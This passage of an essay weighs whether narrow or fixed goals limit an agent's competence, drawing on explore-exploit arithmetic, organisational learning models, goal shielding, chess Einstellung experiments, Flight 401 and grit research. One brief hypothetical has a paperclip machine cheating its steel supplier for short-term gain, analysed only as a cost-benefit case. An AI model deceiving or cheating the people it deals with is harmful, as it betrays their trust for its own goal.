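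Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* addresses a subtler worry, that an agent that wanted steel for its own sake might be better at getting it than one that wanted it only for making paperclips. It argues that every competent agent already has to carry out long chains of tasks without letting one spoil another. An agent building a space probe, for instance, has to lay rails for a cart of titanium, and that job is almost the same whether the agent ultimately wants to hoard matter or turn it into paperclips. The entry adds that even if some final goal made planning take 5 per cent more work, a competent agent could just do the extra work. This is persuasive for an agent that can already plan that far ahead.

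### Two machines

An agent could explore without being curious. Suppose it wants only paperclips and has two machines, but can run only one at a time. Machine A makes 10 clips an hour. Machine B makes either 4 or 14 an hour, each with probability one half, so it averages 9. Running B for an hour will show which rate it has.

With one hour left, the agent should use A, because 10 is more than 9. With 100 hours left, it will make 1,000 clips if it never tries B. Suppose instead that it runs B for the first hour and then keeps whichever machine is better. If B is fast, the agent uses it throughout and makes 1,400 clips. If B is slow, the agent makes 4 clips in the first hour and then 990 on A, for a total of 994. On average, it makes

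0.5 × 1,400 + 0.5 × 994 = 1,197

Now let *n* be the number of hours left. Using only A yields 10*n* clips. Trying B first yields, on average,

0.5 × 14*n* + 0.5 × [4 + 10(*n* − 1)] = 12*n* − 3

This is more than 10*n* when *n* is greater than 1.5, so if we count in whole hours, the agent should try B whenever at least two hours remain. With exactly two hours left, it expects 21 clips from trying B and 20 from staying with A.

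The formula also gives the value of the information. If someone told the agent for free which kind of machine B was, it could use the better machine from the start and average 12 clips an hour instead of 10, a gain of 200 clips over 100 hours. Finding out by trial reduces that gain by 3 clips on average, because the agent has an even chance of losing 6 in the first hour. The agent explores only for the remaining 197 clips. Tarsney connects the general point to Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

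An agent that refused to leave machine A would expect to lose those 197 clips. It would have the same goal as the agent that tried B, but would pursue it rigidly.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The agent needs enough time left to benefit from the knowledge, and it has to care about that time. As Bostrom notes, an agent that heavily discounts the future has little reason to give up anything now for later gains. Suppose the machines will run for ever, but the agent values each hour's clips at only a fraction *d* of the previous hour's. If it tries B, it loses 1 clip now, on average, and gains 2 clips in every later hour. Those later gains are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) clips to it now, which is more than 1 only if *d* is greater than one third. An agent that cares less than a third as much about the next hour as about this one will never try B. Real agents can easily be in this position,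 for example if their task ends within minutes or if their training rewarded only quick results.

The agent also needs accurate beliefs about its options. If it thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that B was fast, it would not try B unless it had at least 14 hours left. If it had recorded B as "a machine that makes 9 an hour", it would never try B, however long it had and however much it wanted clips. A real agent with limited experience could make this mistake, and it might not even know that B existed. Deutsch's machine from 1900 was in that position with uranium, but an agent with a hundred other interests would have been too, unless one of them happened to lead it to study uranium.

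Finally, the agent needs enough computing power to work out what is worth exploring. That is easy with one untested machine. With 20, each of which might be fast or slow, there are more than a million combinations, and the real world has far more than 20 things to try. No real agent can calculate the value of every possible experiment, so it has to rely on short cuts, and curiosity may be one of them. Arbital describes human curiosity as a separate drive that natural selection gave us, whereas a pure paperclip maximiser would calculate the value of information. An agent that can't do that calculation and has no curiosity may never try machine B, even though trying it would bring more clips.

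## The view that the cost depends on the agent and its surroundings

A real agent cannot weigh every option, so it has to ignore most of them. According to the middle position, concentrating on one goal or plan is a way of deciding what to ignore. This saves effort, but the agent loses whatever it would have gained from the things it ignored. The effort saved and the gains lost both vary with the task, so there is no general answer to whether fixation makes an agent less competent.

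### What sticking to a plan buys

Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, measured the trade-off in Tileworld, a simulated grid where a software agent carries tiles to holes and must maintain its fuel supply. Objects appear and vanish while the agent is thinking. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The least committed agent stopped to reconsider whenever it noticed a change, while the most committed one ignored nearly all new options that conflicted with its current plan until it had finished.

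More committed agents tended to score higher. The most committed agent's lead over the least committed was small in a slow world, where there was time to think about everything. It grew as the world sped up, because options expired while the other agent was deliberating. Then it shrank again, because an agent that can finish only a few tasks loses more by missing a good one. The lead was not statistically significant at either extreme, but it never became a deficit. (Plans in Tileworld are short, however. A firm can follow a bad strategy for a decade before it finishes and chooses again.)

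Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, found a similar trade-off in a language model. They had Llama 3.3, which is well behind today's best models, play a survival game similar to Minecraft and search a network it could see only part of. They varied how often it wrote a new plan. An intermediate frequency beat both planning before every move and never planning. By their reasoning, an agent should make a new plan only when

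expected gain from a new plan > cost of computing + cost of delay + cost of instability

The last drawback arises because an agent that keeps changing its plan retraces its steps and switches back and forth between subgoals. A new plan usually helps more as time passes, because the old one fits the situation less well.

Both experiments are about plans, so they bear on rigid pursuit and not directly on narrow or fixed goals. They do show that some stubbornness can make a limited agent more effective.

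### March's model of an organisation

An organisation can also become too stubborn even if none of its members are. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) contrasts exploration with *exploitation*, the refinement of what already works. Exploitation brings benefits soon and fairly reliably, while the results of exploration are uncertain, distant and often negative. An organisation that learns from experience therefore drifts towards exploitation. It may become so good at an inferior method that a better one, which it has barely practised, looks worse.

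In March's computer model, reality consists of 30 facts, each with two possible values. An organisation has 50 members with random beliefs, so on average a member is right about a third of the facts, wrong about a third, and has no opinion on the rest. The organisation has a "code", which represents its rules, procedures and customs, and contains no beliefs at the start.

In each period, a member who disagrees with the code on some fact switches to the code's belief with a probability called the *socialisation rate*. Meanwhile, the code moves towards the majority view among the members whose beliefs are more accurate overall than the code. Nobody checks a belief against reality directly. Eventually all the members agree with the code, and then nothing changes, whether or not the shared beliefs are true.

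March found that organisations ended up knowing more when their members learned from the code slowly, and the most when the code also adapted quickly to the members' beliefs. Each member gains by conforming, because the code is usually more accurate than the average member. But the code can improve only by drawing on people who disagree with it, and if they conform too soon, any correct beliefs the code lacked are lost.

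Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, worked this out exactly for a stripped-down version. Suppose there is one fact, the code is wrong about it, and a single member is right. In each period the code learns from that member with probability *q*, and the member gives in to the code with probability *p*. The truth wins as soon as the code learns it. It disappears if the member gives in and the code has not learned, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*). If neither happens, they try again. The chance that the truth wins in the end is therefore

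*q* / [*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)]

If *q* is 0.5 and the member conforms slowly (*p* = 0.1), the truth prevails about 91 per cent of the time. If the member conforms quickly (*p* = 0.9), the figure falls to about 53 per cent. Fast conformity would also spread a correct code more quickly, but a correct code would prevail even if conformity were slow.

Diversity helps in March's model even when it comes from ignorance. At any given average socialisation rate, a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group. The slow learners supplied most of the new knowledge, and the fast learners got most of the benefit. Replacing some members with newcomers also improved the code if members learned from it quickly. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew was less likely to be in the code already. Where members learned slowly, turnover only did harm,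 because there was already plenty of disagreement.

Turnover is much more valuable in a changing environment. March gave each fact a 2 per cent chance of flipping each period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first, then fell until it was no better than guessing, because everyone had come to agree and nobody was left to notice the changes. When each member had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

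Jo derived the best turnover rate for the simplest case, an organisation with one member and with *p* and *q* both at 0.5. If there is a 1 per cent chance per period that reality is redrawn at random, the best rate is about 11 per cent, and the member is then right about 81 per cent of the time. If the chance is 10 per cent, the best rate rises to about 26 per cent, but this doesn't fully make up for the faster change, and the member is right only 61 per cent of the time.

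The advantage of slow learning depends on what people know at the start. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt March's model and gave the members more wrong beliefs. When the members' starting knowledge was poor enough, the result reversed, and organisations did better if their members learned quickly from the code. Organisations that started with moderate or good knowledge still ended up knowing more than twice as much as those that started with poor knowledge.

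The members in March's model get stuck because quick learning removes the disagreement that further learning depends on. This happens even though they are not obsessed with anything and the model contains no narrow final goal. It is a plausible account of how competent people come to pursue a goal rigidly, although a simulation cannot show how often this happens in real firms.

### Goals that shift as the agent learns

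March's members change their beliefs but not their aims. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues that agents with limited computing power don't divide so cleanly into beliefs and values. If the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is right, an agent's intelligence and goals can each change by any amount without changing the other. Taylor uses *diagonality* for the opposite claim, that final goals converge as intelligence increases, so a sufficiently intelligent agent could want only one thing.

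Taylor rejects both. According to the *obliqueness thesis*, becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values, but not so much that all very intelligent agents end up with the same ones.

One argument for this view starts from the textbook rational agent, which has probabilities and a separate set of values, and picks the action with the highest expected value. Real agents have to use shortcuts, and Taylor expects them to resemble the textbook agent only as they become more intelligent. A less intelligent agent may therefore have no well-defined goal that it could keep unchanged.

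Even in the textbook case, it can be hard to tell beliefs from values. Suppose Ann thinks there is a one-in-five chance of rain and minds getting soaked eight times as much as carrying an umbrella she doesn't need. Ben thinks the chance is one in two and minds getting soaked only twice as much as carrying an unneeded umbrella. For both of them, leaving the umbrella at home has twice the expected harm of taking it, so they both take it, but for different reasons.

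New concepts can also make a goal ambiguous. An agent has to describe what it wants in terms of what it thinks exists, and it may later discover that the world isn't made of those things. Taylor suggests that "paperclip" is a natural category for minds at about the human level but an awkward one for a mind that thinks in terms of more fundamental physics. Such a mind would have to decide what counts as a paperclip, and its original goal might not determine the answer. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating old goals into new concepts.

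However, Taylor thinks values stay partly free, behaving much like the probabilities in *logical induction*. This procedure assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among computer programs, and the probabilities become more consistent the longer the market runs. But some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and different markets may settle on different probabilities for them. Those probabilities also shift as the market runs, and it is hard to know in advance which statements will remain open.

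The thesis does not specify how much values will shift. Taylor guessed that they are about 3 degrees from diagonal, but admitted that it was unclear what question this answered. A critic guessed 60 degrees.

The best objection is that these arguments don't refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. For any coherent goal described in concepts that match reality closely, there should be some course of learning that produces a very intelligent agent with that goal. Taylor argued that internal processes with their own aims might take over such an agent. The critic replied that an intelligent agent could foresee this and design something like an immune system against it. Taylor agrees that an agent like the paperclip maximiser seems possible, so the remaining dispute is mostly about which agents are likely.

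The objection is sound, and it limits what the obliqueness thesis can show about competence. An agent does not become less able when its goal shifts as it learns. The thesis matters more for an agent that resists the shift. To keep the original meaning of its goal, such an agent might have to reject better concepts, and it would then understand the world less well than its rivals. But it could often use both the old and the new concepts, as physicists do when they know that a table is mostly empty space and still think of it as a solid object in daily life.

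### When fixation should hurt most

An agent that has stopped learning should do badly in a changing environment, as March's organisation did without turnover. But Posen and Levinthal's *Chasing a Moving Target* (2012) argues that faster change does not always call for more exploration, because new knowledge also goes out of date. In their model, a decision-maker chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. According to Chanda and colleagues' summary, an even split between exploring and exploiting was best in a stable world, and heavy turbulence eventually favoured more exploitation. LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014) objected that the decision-maker was learning from stale evidence and that the analysis overlooked the long run. When they let the decision-maker discard old evidence, some of the conclusions needed qualifying. So trusting old information for too long may be a greater danger in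 a changing world than exploring too little.

Fixation should also be harmful when an agent pursues a poor proxy for its real goal. In March's model, agreement with the code is a proxy for being right, which is useful for each member but can leave the whole organisation wrong. The harm should be greater the harder an agent pursues its proxy and the less often it checks the proxy against its real goal.

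Scarce attention can make fixation either harmful or helpful. A limited agent that looks only at its goal will miss some things that affect that goal, which an agent with unlimited attention could notice. But scarce attention is also why commitment helped in Tileworld, and psychologists study a similar trade-off between stability and flexibility in people. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) had people choose routes through a branching tree of treasure chests, with 100 participants in each of three experiments. They made the numbers on the chests less reliable, changed them during play, or sometimes reversed the player's choice of left or right. In every case, people spent less time thinking before their first move as the uncertainty grew. That may be sensible, since planning achieves less when the plan is likely to be disrupted.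 Fixation should hurt most when attention is scarce and the agent has been ignoring something important.

Finally, other parties may retaliate. Suppose a paperclip machine gains 50,000 clips immediately by cheating a supplier, but the supplier then charges more for steel, which reduces the machine's output by 1,000 clips a day. Cheating produces more clips overall only if the machine needs the supplier for fewer than 50 more days. But a supplier who knew the machine's goal could predict the betrayal and might refuse to deal with it, unless the machine could rewrite its goals in the way Bostrom described.

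Rivals can hurt an agent without retaliating. March showed that a higher average performance always helps against one competitor, at least when results follow a bell curve. When many compete and only the best wins, occasional exceptional results matter more. An agent that perfects one reliable method might raise its average and still be less likely to win.

Pinker could object that these circumstances are common, because nearly all work outside a board game involves change, imperfect measures, limited attention and other people. On his account, an agent that copes with them is already balancing many goals. Deutsch would add that some changes call for new values as well as new beliefs. Yudkowsky would probably answer that these conditions are all practical problems that a capable agent can foresee and work around while keeping its final goal. If so, a fixated goal should limit agents less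 as they become more capable. The middle position allows for that, but leaves open how quickly the limitation shrinks and whether it ever disappears.

Several disputed points can be tested against evidence. For humans, these are whether commitment to one goal makes people slower to abandon a failing plan, and whether organisations with a single target do badly on the target itself or only on what it leaves out. For machines, they are whether a program can learn broad skills from one narrow reward, whether training on checkable answers narrows what a language model can do, and whether AI agents with one objective stay competent over long tasks or get stuck. Evidence can also test whether training and competition eliminate narrow goals.

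## What commitment to one goal does to human thinking and persistence

Commitment to a goal could make people slow to abandon a failing plan in two ways. It could push other things out of mind, so that they don't notice the plan is failing, or it could make them unwilling to stop once they notice. Psychologists have studied lapses of attention mostly in laboratory tasks that take seconds or minutes, and the refusal to stop mostly through questionnaires about goals that last months or years.

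### How one goal pushes out others

*Goal shielding* is the suppression of other goals while one goal is active. In *Forgetting all else*, Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002) looked for it in six studies by measuring how easily a goal comes to mind. In the basic task, participants named some of their goals. A computer then briefly flashed a word for one of these goals and showed a word for another, and participants responded to the second word as quickly as possible. A slow response suggests that the second goal has become harder to think of.

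Bringing one goal to mind slowed people's responses to their other goals, especially when they were strongly committed to the first. Anxiety, general tenacity and a dislike of leaving questions open also affected how much people suppressed their other goals.

The suppression was weaker for goals that helped with the active one and stronger for goals that served the same larger purpose. Suppose someone wants to get fit and has committed to running. Buying better shoes should stay easy to think of because it helps with running, while swimming should become harder to think of because it is another way to get fit. This is usually useful, since a runner who keeps reconsidering swimming may end up doing neither. But if the runner injures a knee and needs an alternative, the same suppression could make it harder to think of swimming.

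So commitment to one means of reaching a goal could make alternatives harder to think of, which could plausibly lead to rigid pursuit. But a slow response to a word doesn't show that someone would fail to change plans when it matters. The task measures what comes to mind, not performance or wellbeing. The goals were ones people cared about, but they weren't especially narrow or fixed.

Niu, Liu and Niu (2025), in *Internal security vs. external options*, used goal shielding to explain misconduct at work. They surveyed 273 employees in China and then another 316. People who felt less secure in their current job were more likely to care only about the bottom line, which in turn was linked to admitting unethical acts that helped their employer. Pursuing this narrow goal mostly harms customers and the public. The surveys don't show that these employees were worse at improving the bottom line,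 and can't establish that suppressed goals caused the misconduct.

### Stability and flexibility

Goal shielding suggests that people who concentrate well should be bad at changing course. Psychologists call the two abilities *cognitive stability* and *cognitive flexibility*, and usually test them by having people switch between two simple tasks.

For example, a cue might tell participants to judge either whether a digit is odd or even, or whether it is below or above 5. The left key means "odd" in the first task and "below 5" in the second, and the right key means "even" or "above 5". A 3 requires the left key in both tasks, but a 7 requires the left key in the first and the right key in the second. If participants are much slower with a 7 than with a 3, the irrelevant task is interfering and their stability is low. If they are much slower just after the task changes, they have a high *switch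 cost* and their flexibility is low.

Serrien and O'Regan (2019), in *Stability and flexibility in cognitive control*, describe a common picture of the trade-off between the two, in which goals are basins in a landscape and the mind is a ball resting in one of them. A deep basin holds the ball in place when a distraction nudges it, but also makes the ball harder to push out when the goal should change.

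Musslick, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints associated with cognitive control and the stability-flexibility dilemma*, built this picture into a small neural network. It has one unit for each of two tasks. Each unit excites itself and inhibits the other, and a cue gives extra input to the unit for the current task. A unit's activity depends on its total input *x*, averaged over recent trials:

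activity = 1 / (1 + e^(−*gx*))

The *gain*, *g*, controls how sharply a unit responds to its input. Raising the gain makes the basins deeper.

We can calculate the effect of gain by hand from the settings that Musslick and colleagues published. At a gain of 1, the unit for the current task settles at about 0.80 and the unit for the other task at about 0.40. At a gain of 3, they settle at about 1.00 and 0.06. When a stimulus calls for different responses in the two tasks, the pull towards the correct response is proportional to the difference between the two units' values. That difference is about 0.40 at low gain and 0.94 at high gain, so the irrelevant task interferes far less at high gain.

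On the next trial after the cue changes, the two units in the low-gain network are almost equally active, so when the stimulus calls for a different response in each task, the network responds at about chance. In the high-gain network, the unit for the old task is still more active by about 0.49, which biases the network towards the wrong answer.

The gain that produced the fewest errors overall fell steadily as Musslick and colleagues raised the chance of a task change from 10 to 90 per cent. Moderate concentration works better when tasks change often, which may explain why people seem to hold back from concentrating as hard as they can.

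However, a single setting controls both abilities in this network, so the trade-off is built in. People may be able to control the two separately. In 2022 the psychologists Raphael Geddert and Tobias Egner varied how often the two tasks called for different responses separately from how often the task changed, and people adjusted their stability and flexibility independently. In *Contextual control demands determine whether stability and flexibility trade off* (2024), they reanalysed those data and ran a new version of the experiment. They found a trade-off when the situation encouraged only stability or only flexibility, but generally not when it encouraged both or neither.

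Geddert, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling of control over task switching and cross-task interference*, fitted four mathematical models to two sets of results. The two models that placed stability and flexibility on a single scale could not reproduce the main patterns in people's behaviour, while the two with separate scales could. The model that predicted best allowed the two abilities to affect each other but did not require it, so a trade-off could appear in some people and situations but not in others.

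Some researchers still argue that stability and flexibility trade off. Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Control dilemma*, found that more frequent distractors made people more stable and less flexible, and that a model with a single setting for both fitted best. Janker, Musslick and Dreisbach, in *Control Dilemmas Exist on Different Levels of Information Processing*, argue that experimenters can miss a trade-off by influencing stability and flexibility at different levels. Their participants switched between two sorting tasks while ignoring distractors. In all three experiments, after people had shielded themselves against a distractor from the other task, they did better on the next trial if the task stayed the same and worse if it changed.

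It seems most likely that shielding one task from another makes switching somewhat harder, but that people can often be focused and ready to switch at the same time. That weakens the argument that single-mindedness must make people inflexible. The effects of switching in these experiments are also small. In Serrien and O'Regan's study, 42 people who chose their own task took 937 milliseconds to respond after switching and 880 after repeating. When a cue told people to change tasks, accuracy fell from 85 to 80 per cent. These experiments measured performance on tasks the experimenter supplied, such as classifying digits, rather than on goals people had held for years.

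People can get stuck in a habit of switching tasks, just as they can get stuck repeating one. Held, Goris and Braem (2026), in *Balancing Cognitive Flexibility and Stability*, analysed 412 people who earned larger rewards for doing well either when the task changed or when it stayed the same. When people could later choose tasks freely, those who had been rewarded more for switching switched more often. When the experimenters reversed the rewards, people found the old habit hard to unlearn.

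### When a familiar solution hides a better one

People can get stuck on a method even when they have only one goal and nothing is competing with it. The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 with imaginary jugs of water. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, give an example with jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, from which volunteers had to measure out 100. They could fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice:

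127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins gave volunteers five problems that needed the same method, then problems that also had a short cut. For example, jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units give 20 units by the long method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but also by 23 − 3. More than 80 per cent missed the short cut. When Luchins then gave them a problem that only the short cut would solve, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of people who had not practised the long method. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung* effect, from a German word for a mental set.

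Solving five practice problems doesn't make someone an expert, and expertise might protect people from the effect or make it worse. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested this with 34 strong chess players. They showed the players a position with two ways to force a win. One was the "smothered mate", a well-known five-move sequence in which White sacrifices the queen to trap Black's king behind its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves.

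The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win, and thought aloud as they worked. Those who missed the three-move win then saw an almost identical position, with one black bishop on a different square. The change ruled out the smothered mate but not the three-move win. A group of 24 weaker players saw only this second position, to show how hard the three-move win was to find without the smothered mate to distract them.

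| Players | Number | Found the short win with the familiar win available | Found it with the familiar win removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International Masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | 8 | not tested | 0% |

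All the stronger players who missed the short win found it once the familiar smothered mate was impossible, so they had the skill to see it. When the smothered mate was possible, Candidate Masters did no better than average players did when it was impossible. Candidate Masters are about three standard deviations above the average rated player and would almost never lose to one. The performance of Masters and International Masters dropped by roughly the same amount. The estimate of three standard deviations is rough because there were only 6 to 11 players at each level.

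Players who missed the short win would not have lost the game, because both sequences force checkmate. But Bilalić and colleagues got similar results with other positions, where they asked only for the best move and the less familiar move gave a larger advantage.

After spotting the smothered mate, the players all said they were searching for a shorter win. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describe tracking the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. Players who had found the smothered mate kept looking at the squares that mattered for it and spent little time on those they needed for the shorter win. Without their knowing it, their first idea guided their eyes, and they mostly saw things that fitted it.

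Other players didn't expect this either. Twelve experts who saw both solutions predicted that 59 per cent of Candidate Masters would find the short one, but none had. They predicted that 74 per cent of Masters would find it, and 18 per cent did.

Stronger players were more likely to find the short win. Each drop of 100 rating points cut the odds of finding it by a factor of 3.67, so a drop of 200 points, or one standard deviation, cut them about thirteenfold. The Grand Masters also noticed the smothered mate first, but typically found the better solution about seven seconds later. The players who failed spent a similar time looking, so longer searching does not explain the Grand Masters' success. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the rarer pattern was better established in the Grand Masters' memories, so it came to mind before they stopped searching.

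These experiments are about rigid pursuit, and they measure performance directly. Everyone had the same goal, so the results can't show whether a narrow or fixed goal makes the effect worse. They do support the idea that fixation limits agents less as they become more capable, at least within a single field. The protection probably came from deep knowledge of chess, so a Grand Master might get as stuck as anyone else on problems outside it.

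Experts also find it easier to drop a familiar move when it is a blunder, and they gradually look away from it. The most dangerous plan may therefore be one that works fairly well, because nothing goes wrong to prompt a search for a better one. March saw the same danger in organisations that perfect an inferior method.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami when the light that should have confirmed the nose wheel was down failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold that height, and tried to find out what was wrong. The captain sent the flight engineer below the cockpit to look at the wheel, while the pilots struggled with the light fitting.

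At some point the autopilot stopped holding the plane's height, probably because somebody had leaned on the control column. The plane began to descend so gently that nobody felt it. A cockpit chime warned that the plane had left its set height, but nobody reacted. The plane crashed in the Everglades, killing 101 of the 176 people on board. The nose wheel had been down, but the bulbs in its light had burnt out.

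The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew failed to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes before the crash because the light had distracted them. Their final goal was still to land safely, and checking the wheel was a sensible instrumental goal. But it absorbed their attention so completely that they stopped checking the instruments, on which a safe landing most depended.

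The crash was a failure by the crew's own standard, which makes it stronger evidence of self-limitation than the ambulance figures or the employees' misconduct. Whereas the chess players missed a better solution to the problem they were working on, the pilots missed a different and more urgent problem. A single crash can't show how often such fixation happens, and people remember this one because it ended so badly. Other crews have presumably become absorbed in a faulty light and noticed the danger in time.

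### Sticking with a goal for years

Attention can't explain why someone spends ten years on a failing business, since the owner has had plenty of time to notice the failure. Research on long-term persistence deals more directly with fixed goals, although it relies heavily on self-reports.

The best-known measure is *grit*, which the psychologist Angela Duckworth and her colleagues defined as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Their questionnaire covers perseverance of effort, with statements such as "I finish whatever I begin", and consistency of interests, on which people score lower if they agree that their interests change from year to year. Consistency is closer to having a fixed goal, because somebody could score highly on perseverance and still take up a new goal every year.

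Credé, Tynan and Harms (2017), in *Much Ado About Grit*, combined results from 88 samples covering 66,807 people. Overall grit had a correlation of about 0.18 with academic performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was about 0.26 for perseverance and only 0.10 for consistency of interests. Squaring these figures gives the share of the differences in academic performance that each accounts for, which is about 7 per cent for perseverance and about 1 per cent for consistency. Grit was also hard to tell apart from conscientiousness, an older measure of how organised and hard-working people are, because the two had a correlation of 0.84.

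Keeping the same interests is only weakly linked to better performance in these figures, though they don't suggest that it does harm. School grades may be a poor test, because students whose interests change still take the same exams as everyone else, which partly protects them from the consequences of changing their minds. The correlations also compare different people, so they don't show what would happen if one person held a goal more firmly.

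Lucas and colleagues (2015), in *When the going gets tough*, studied the downsides of grit. Grittier participants spent longer on individual hard items, even though this put them at risk of not finishing the task. In a game, they worked harder and persisted longer when they were losing, and they were more willing to risk losing money than to quit. Their rigid pursuit of a goal therefore risked worse results by the task's own measure. They also felt more positive about the task and expected to do better at it, which partly explained why they persisted. What looks like stubbornness may therefore partly be a mistaken belief about the chance of success, since an agent with the same goal and a more accurate forecast would have quit earlier.

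Giving up on a goal has its own literature. Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, combined 235 studies of how people adjust their goals when they run into difficulty. They separated *disengagement* (letting a goal go), *reengagement* (taking up a new or modified one) and *flexibility*, a general openness to changing one's goals or how one pursues them. Some of their average correlations were:

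| | Progress towards goals | Wellbeing | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | −0.13 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.12 |
| Reengagement | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.26 | −0.21 |
| Flexibility | 0.16 | 0.33 | −0.27 |

"Distress" here includes stress, anxiety and depression, so a negative number is good. People who let goals go tended to report less distress but not more wellbeing. Those who found something else to pursue tended to have less distress and more wellbeing.

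People who stop trying to reach a goal naturally make less progress towards it, so the figure of −0.13 does not show that quitting was a mistake. Judging that would require knowing whether the goal was still achievable and what else they did with their time.

The result for flexibility is more relevant to competence. Flexible people made slightly more progress, and the correlation rose to 0.26 in the nine samples from experiments or studies that followed people over time. They were also slightly more persistent, with a correlation of 0.09, though from only three samples. Being open to change therefore does not seem to make people give up easily, and it may help them keep going, perhaps because people who can try a different approach have less reason to abandon the goal.

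Riddell and colleagues rate this body of evidence as low to moderate in quality. Only about 36 per cent of the studies followed people over time or ran experiments. There were signs that journals had favoured positive results, and findings varied widely between studies. Most researchers also relied on questionnaires about people's general tendencies, which can't cleanly separate a fixed goal from rigid pursuit. Someone who calls themselves flexible might mean that they change what they want or only how they pursue it. Reengagement is ambiguous in the same way because it includes finding another way to reach the same higher goal. Yudkowsky could therefore accept nearly all of these benefits and say that a machine with one final goal would have them too.

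The larger correlations are with wellbeing and distress, which affect effectiveness only indirectly. A miserable person may sleep badly, work badly or stop working, and a machine might have nothing equivalent.

People also sometimes give up goals they have committed to. In three samples with 837 people, those who had received negative feedback about whether a goal suited them were more likely to let it go (r = 0.45). This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only three samples.

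### Specialising early

Athletes and musicians who devote their childhood to one activity come closer to lifelong single-mindedness. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich et al., 2025, *Science*) reviewed evidence on nearly 35,000 people who reached world-class level as adults, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and classical composers.

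The best young performers and the best adult performers were mostly different people, with an overlap of around 10 per cent. Outstanding young performers tended to have practised one discipline intensively and improved fast. Compared with adults just below their level, world-class adults tended to have practised their main discipline less and other disciplines more early on, and to have improved more gradually at first.

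Güllich and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. People who try several activities have a better chance of finding one that suits them. Varied practice may also teach them how to learn, and they may run less risk of injury or burnout. Trying several activities is much like what the paperclip agent did when it spent an hour finding out how fast machine B was. A child who tries fencing, rowing and cycling falls behind one who only rows, but may find a sport that suits them much better.

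This is evidence about performance, and the performance is real success in the person's own field. However, it concerns narrow *training* more than narrow goals. A child with an unshakeable wish to win an Olympic medal could still spend years trying different sports, and most of these adults eventually specialised. The comparisons are also between people who differ in many other ways. Some children may be able to afford variety because they are so talented that they can start late and still catch up. So the review counts against early specialisation as the usual route to the very top, without showing that a particular child would do better by taking up a second sport. (Someone who only wants to be the best under-14 in the country might reasonably specialise at once.)

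### Would a machine pay the same costs?

A machine might avoid some of these drawbacks if they come from the limits of human attention. Flight 401 suggests as much, because the altitude warning detected the descent without keeping the equipment from doing anything else. A computer can run such checks constantly with little computing power, whereas a pilot who is studying a light fitting can't also read an altimeter.

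Switch costs can occur without a tired or overloaded brain. The network that Musslick and colleagues simulated has them because activity for the old task takes time to fade. A program that stores its current task as an entry in memory can avoid that delay by overwriting the entry. Whether a machine shares this human limitation therefore depends on how it represents its goals, and people who build a system from neural networks can't assume that it will switch without delay.

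The Einstellung effect also depends on how a system searches. Suppose each side in a chess game has about 30 legal moves per turn. A three-move win takes five turns, three for White and two for Black, so there are about 30⁵, or 24 million, possible sequences. A computer can check them all, so it will find the short win no matter how attractive the smothered mate looks. A five-move win takes nine turns, or nearly 20 trillion sequences. Most real problems are far larger than that, so a machine also has to choose where to look. If its first promising idea guides that choice, it can make the same mistake as the Candidate Masters, and AI agents do sometimes get stuck on a failing approach.

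Other costs have little to do with attention. The gritty players who stayed in a losing game knew they were losing, and stayed partly because they expected things to improve. A machine with no pride might also overrate its chances and stay. Young athletes benefit from variety because they don't know in advance what they will be good at. A machine in that position has the same reason to experiment, although it may be able to try several options at once by running many copies of itself.

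## What narrow targets do to organisations

Most people at work pursue goals that somebody else has set, and their pay or their job may depend on the result. Decades of research on goal-setting mostly show that narrow targets make people better at what the targets measure.

### What hard targets improve

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham based *goal-setting theory* on a comparison between two groups. Researchers give one group a specific, difficult goal, such as solving a certain number of anagrams, and tell the other to do its best. The group with the hard goal usually does better. *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation* (Seijts, Latham and colleagues, 2004) reports that more than 500 studies support this finding. Mento, Steel and Karren cite an earlier review in which 96 per cent of the laboratory and field studies had the same result.

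In a 2002 summary of their work, Locke and Latham reported that people given hard goals outperformed people told to "do your best" by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations, depending on the pooled analysis. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a hard goal would outperform 66 to 79 per cent of those told to do their best, which is a large effect for a one-sentence instruction.

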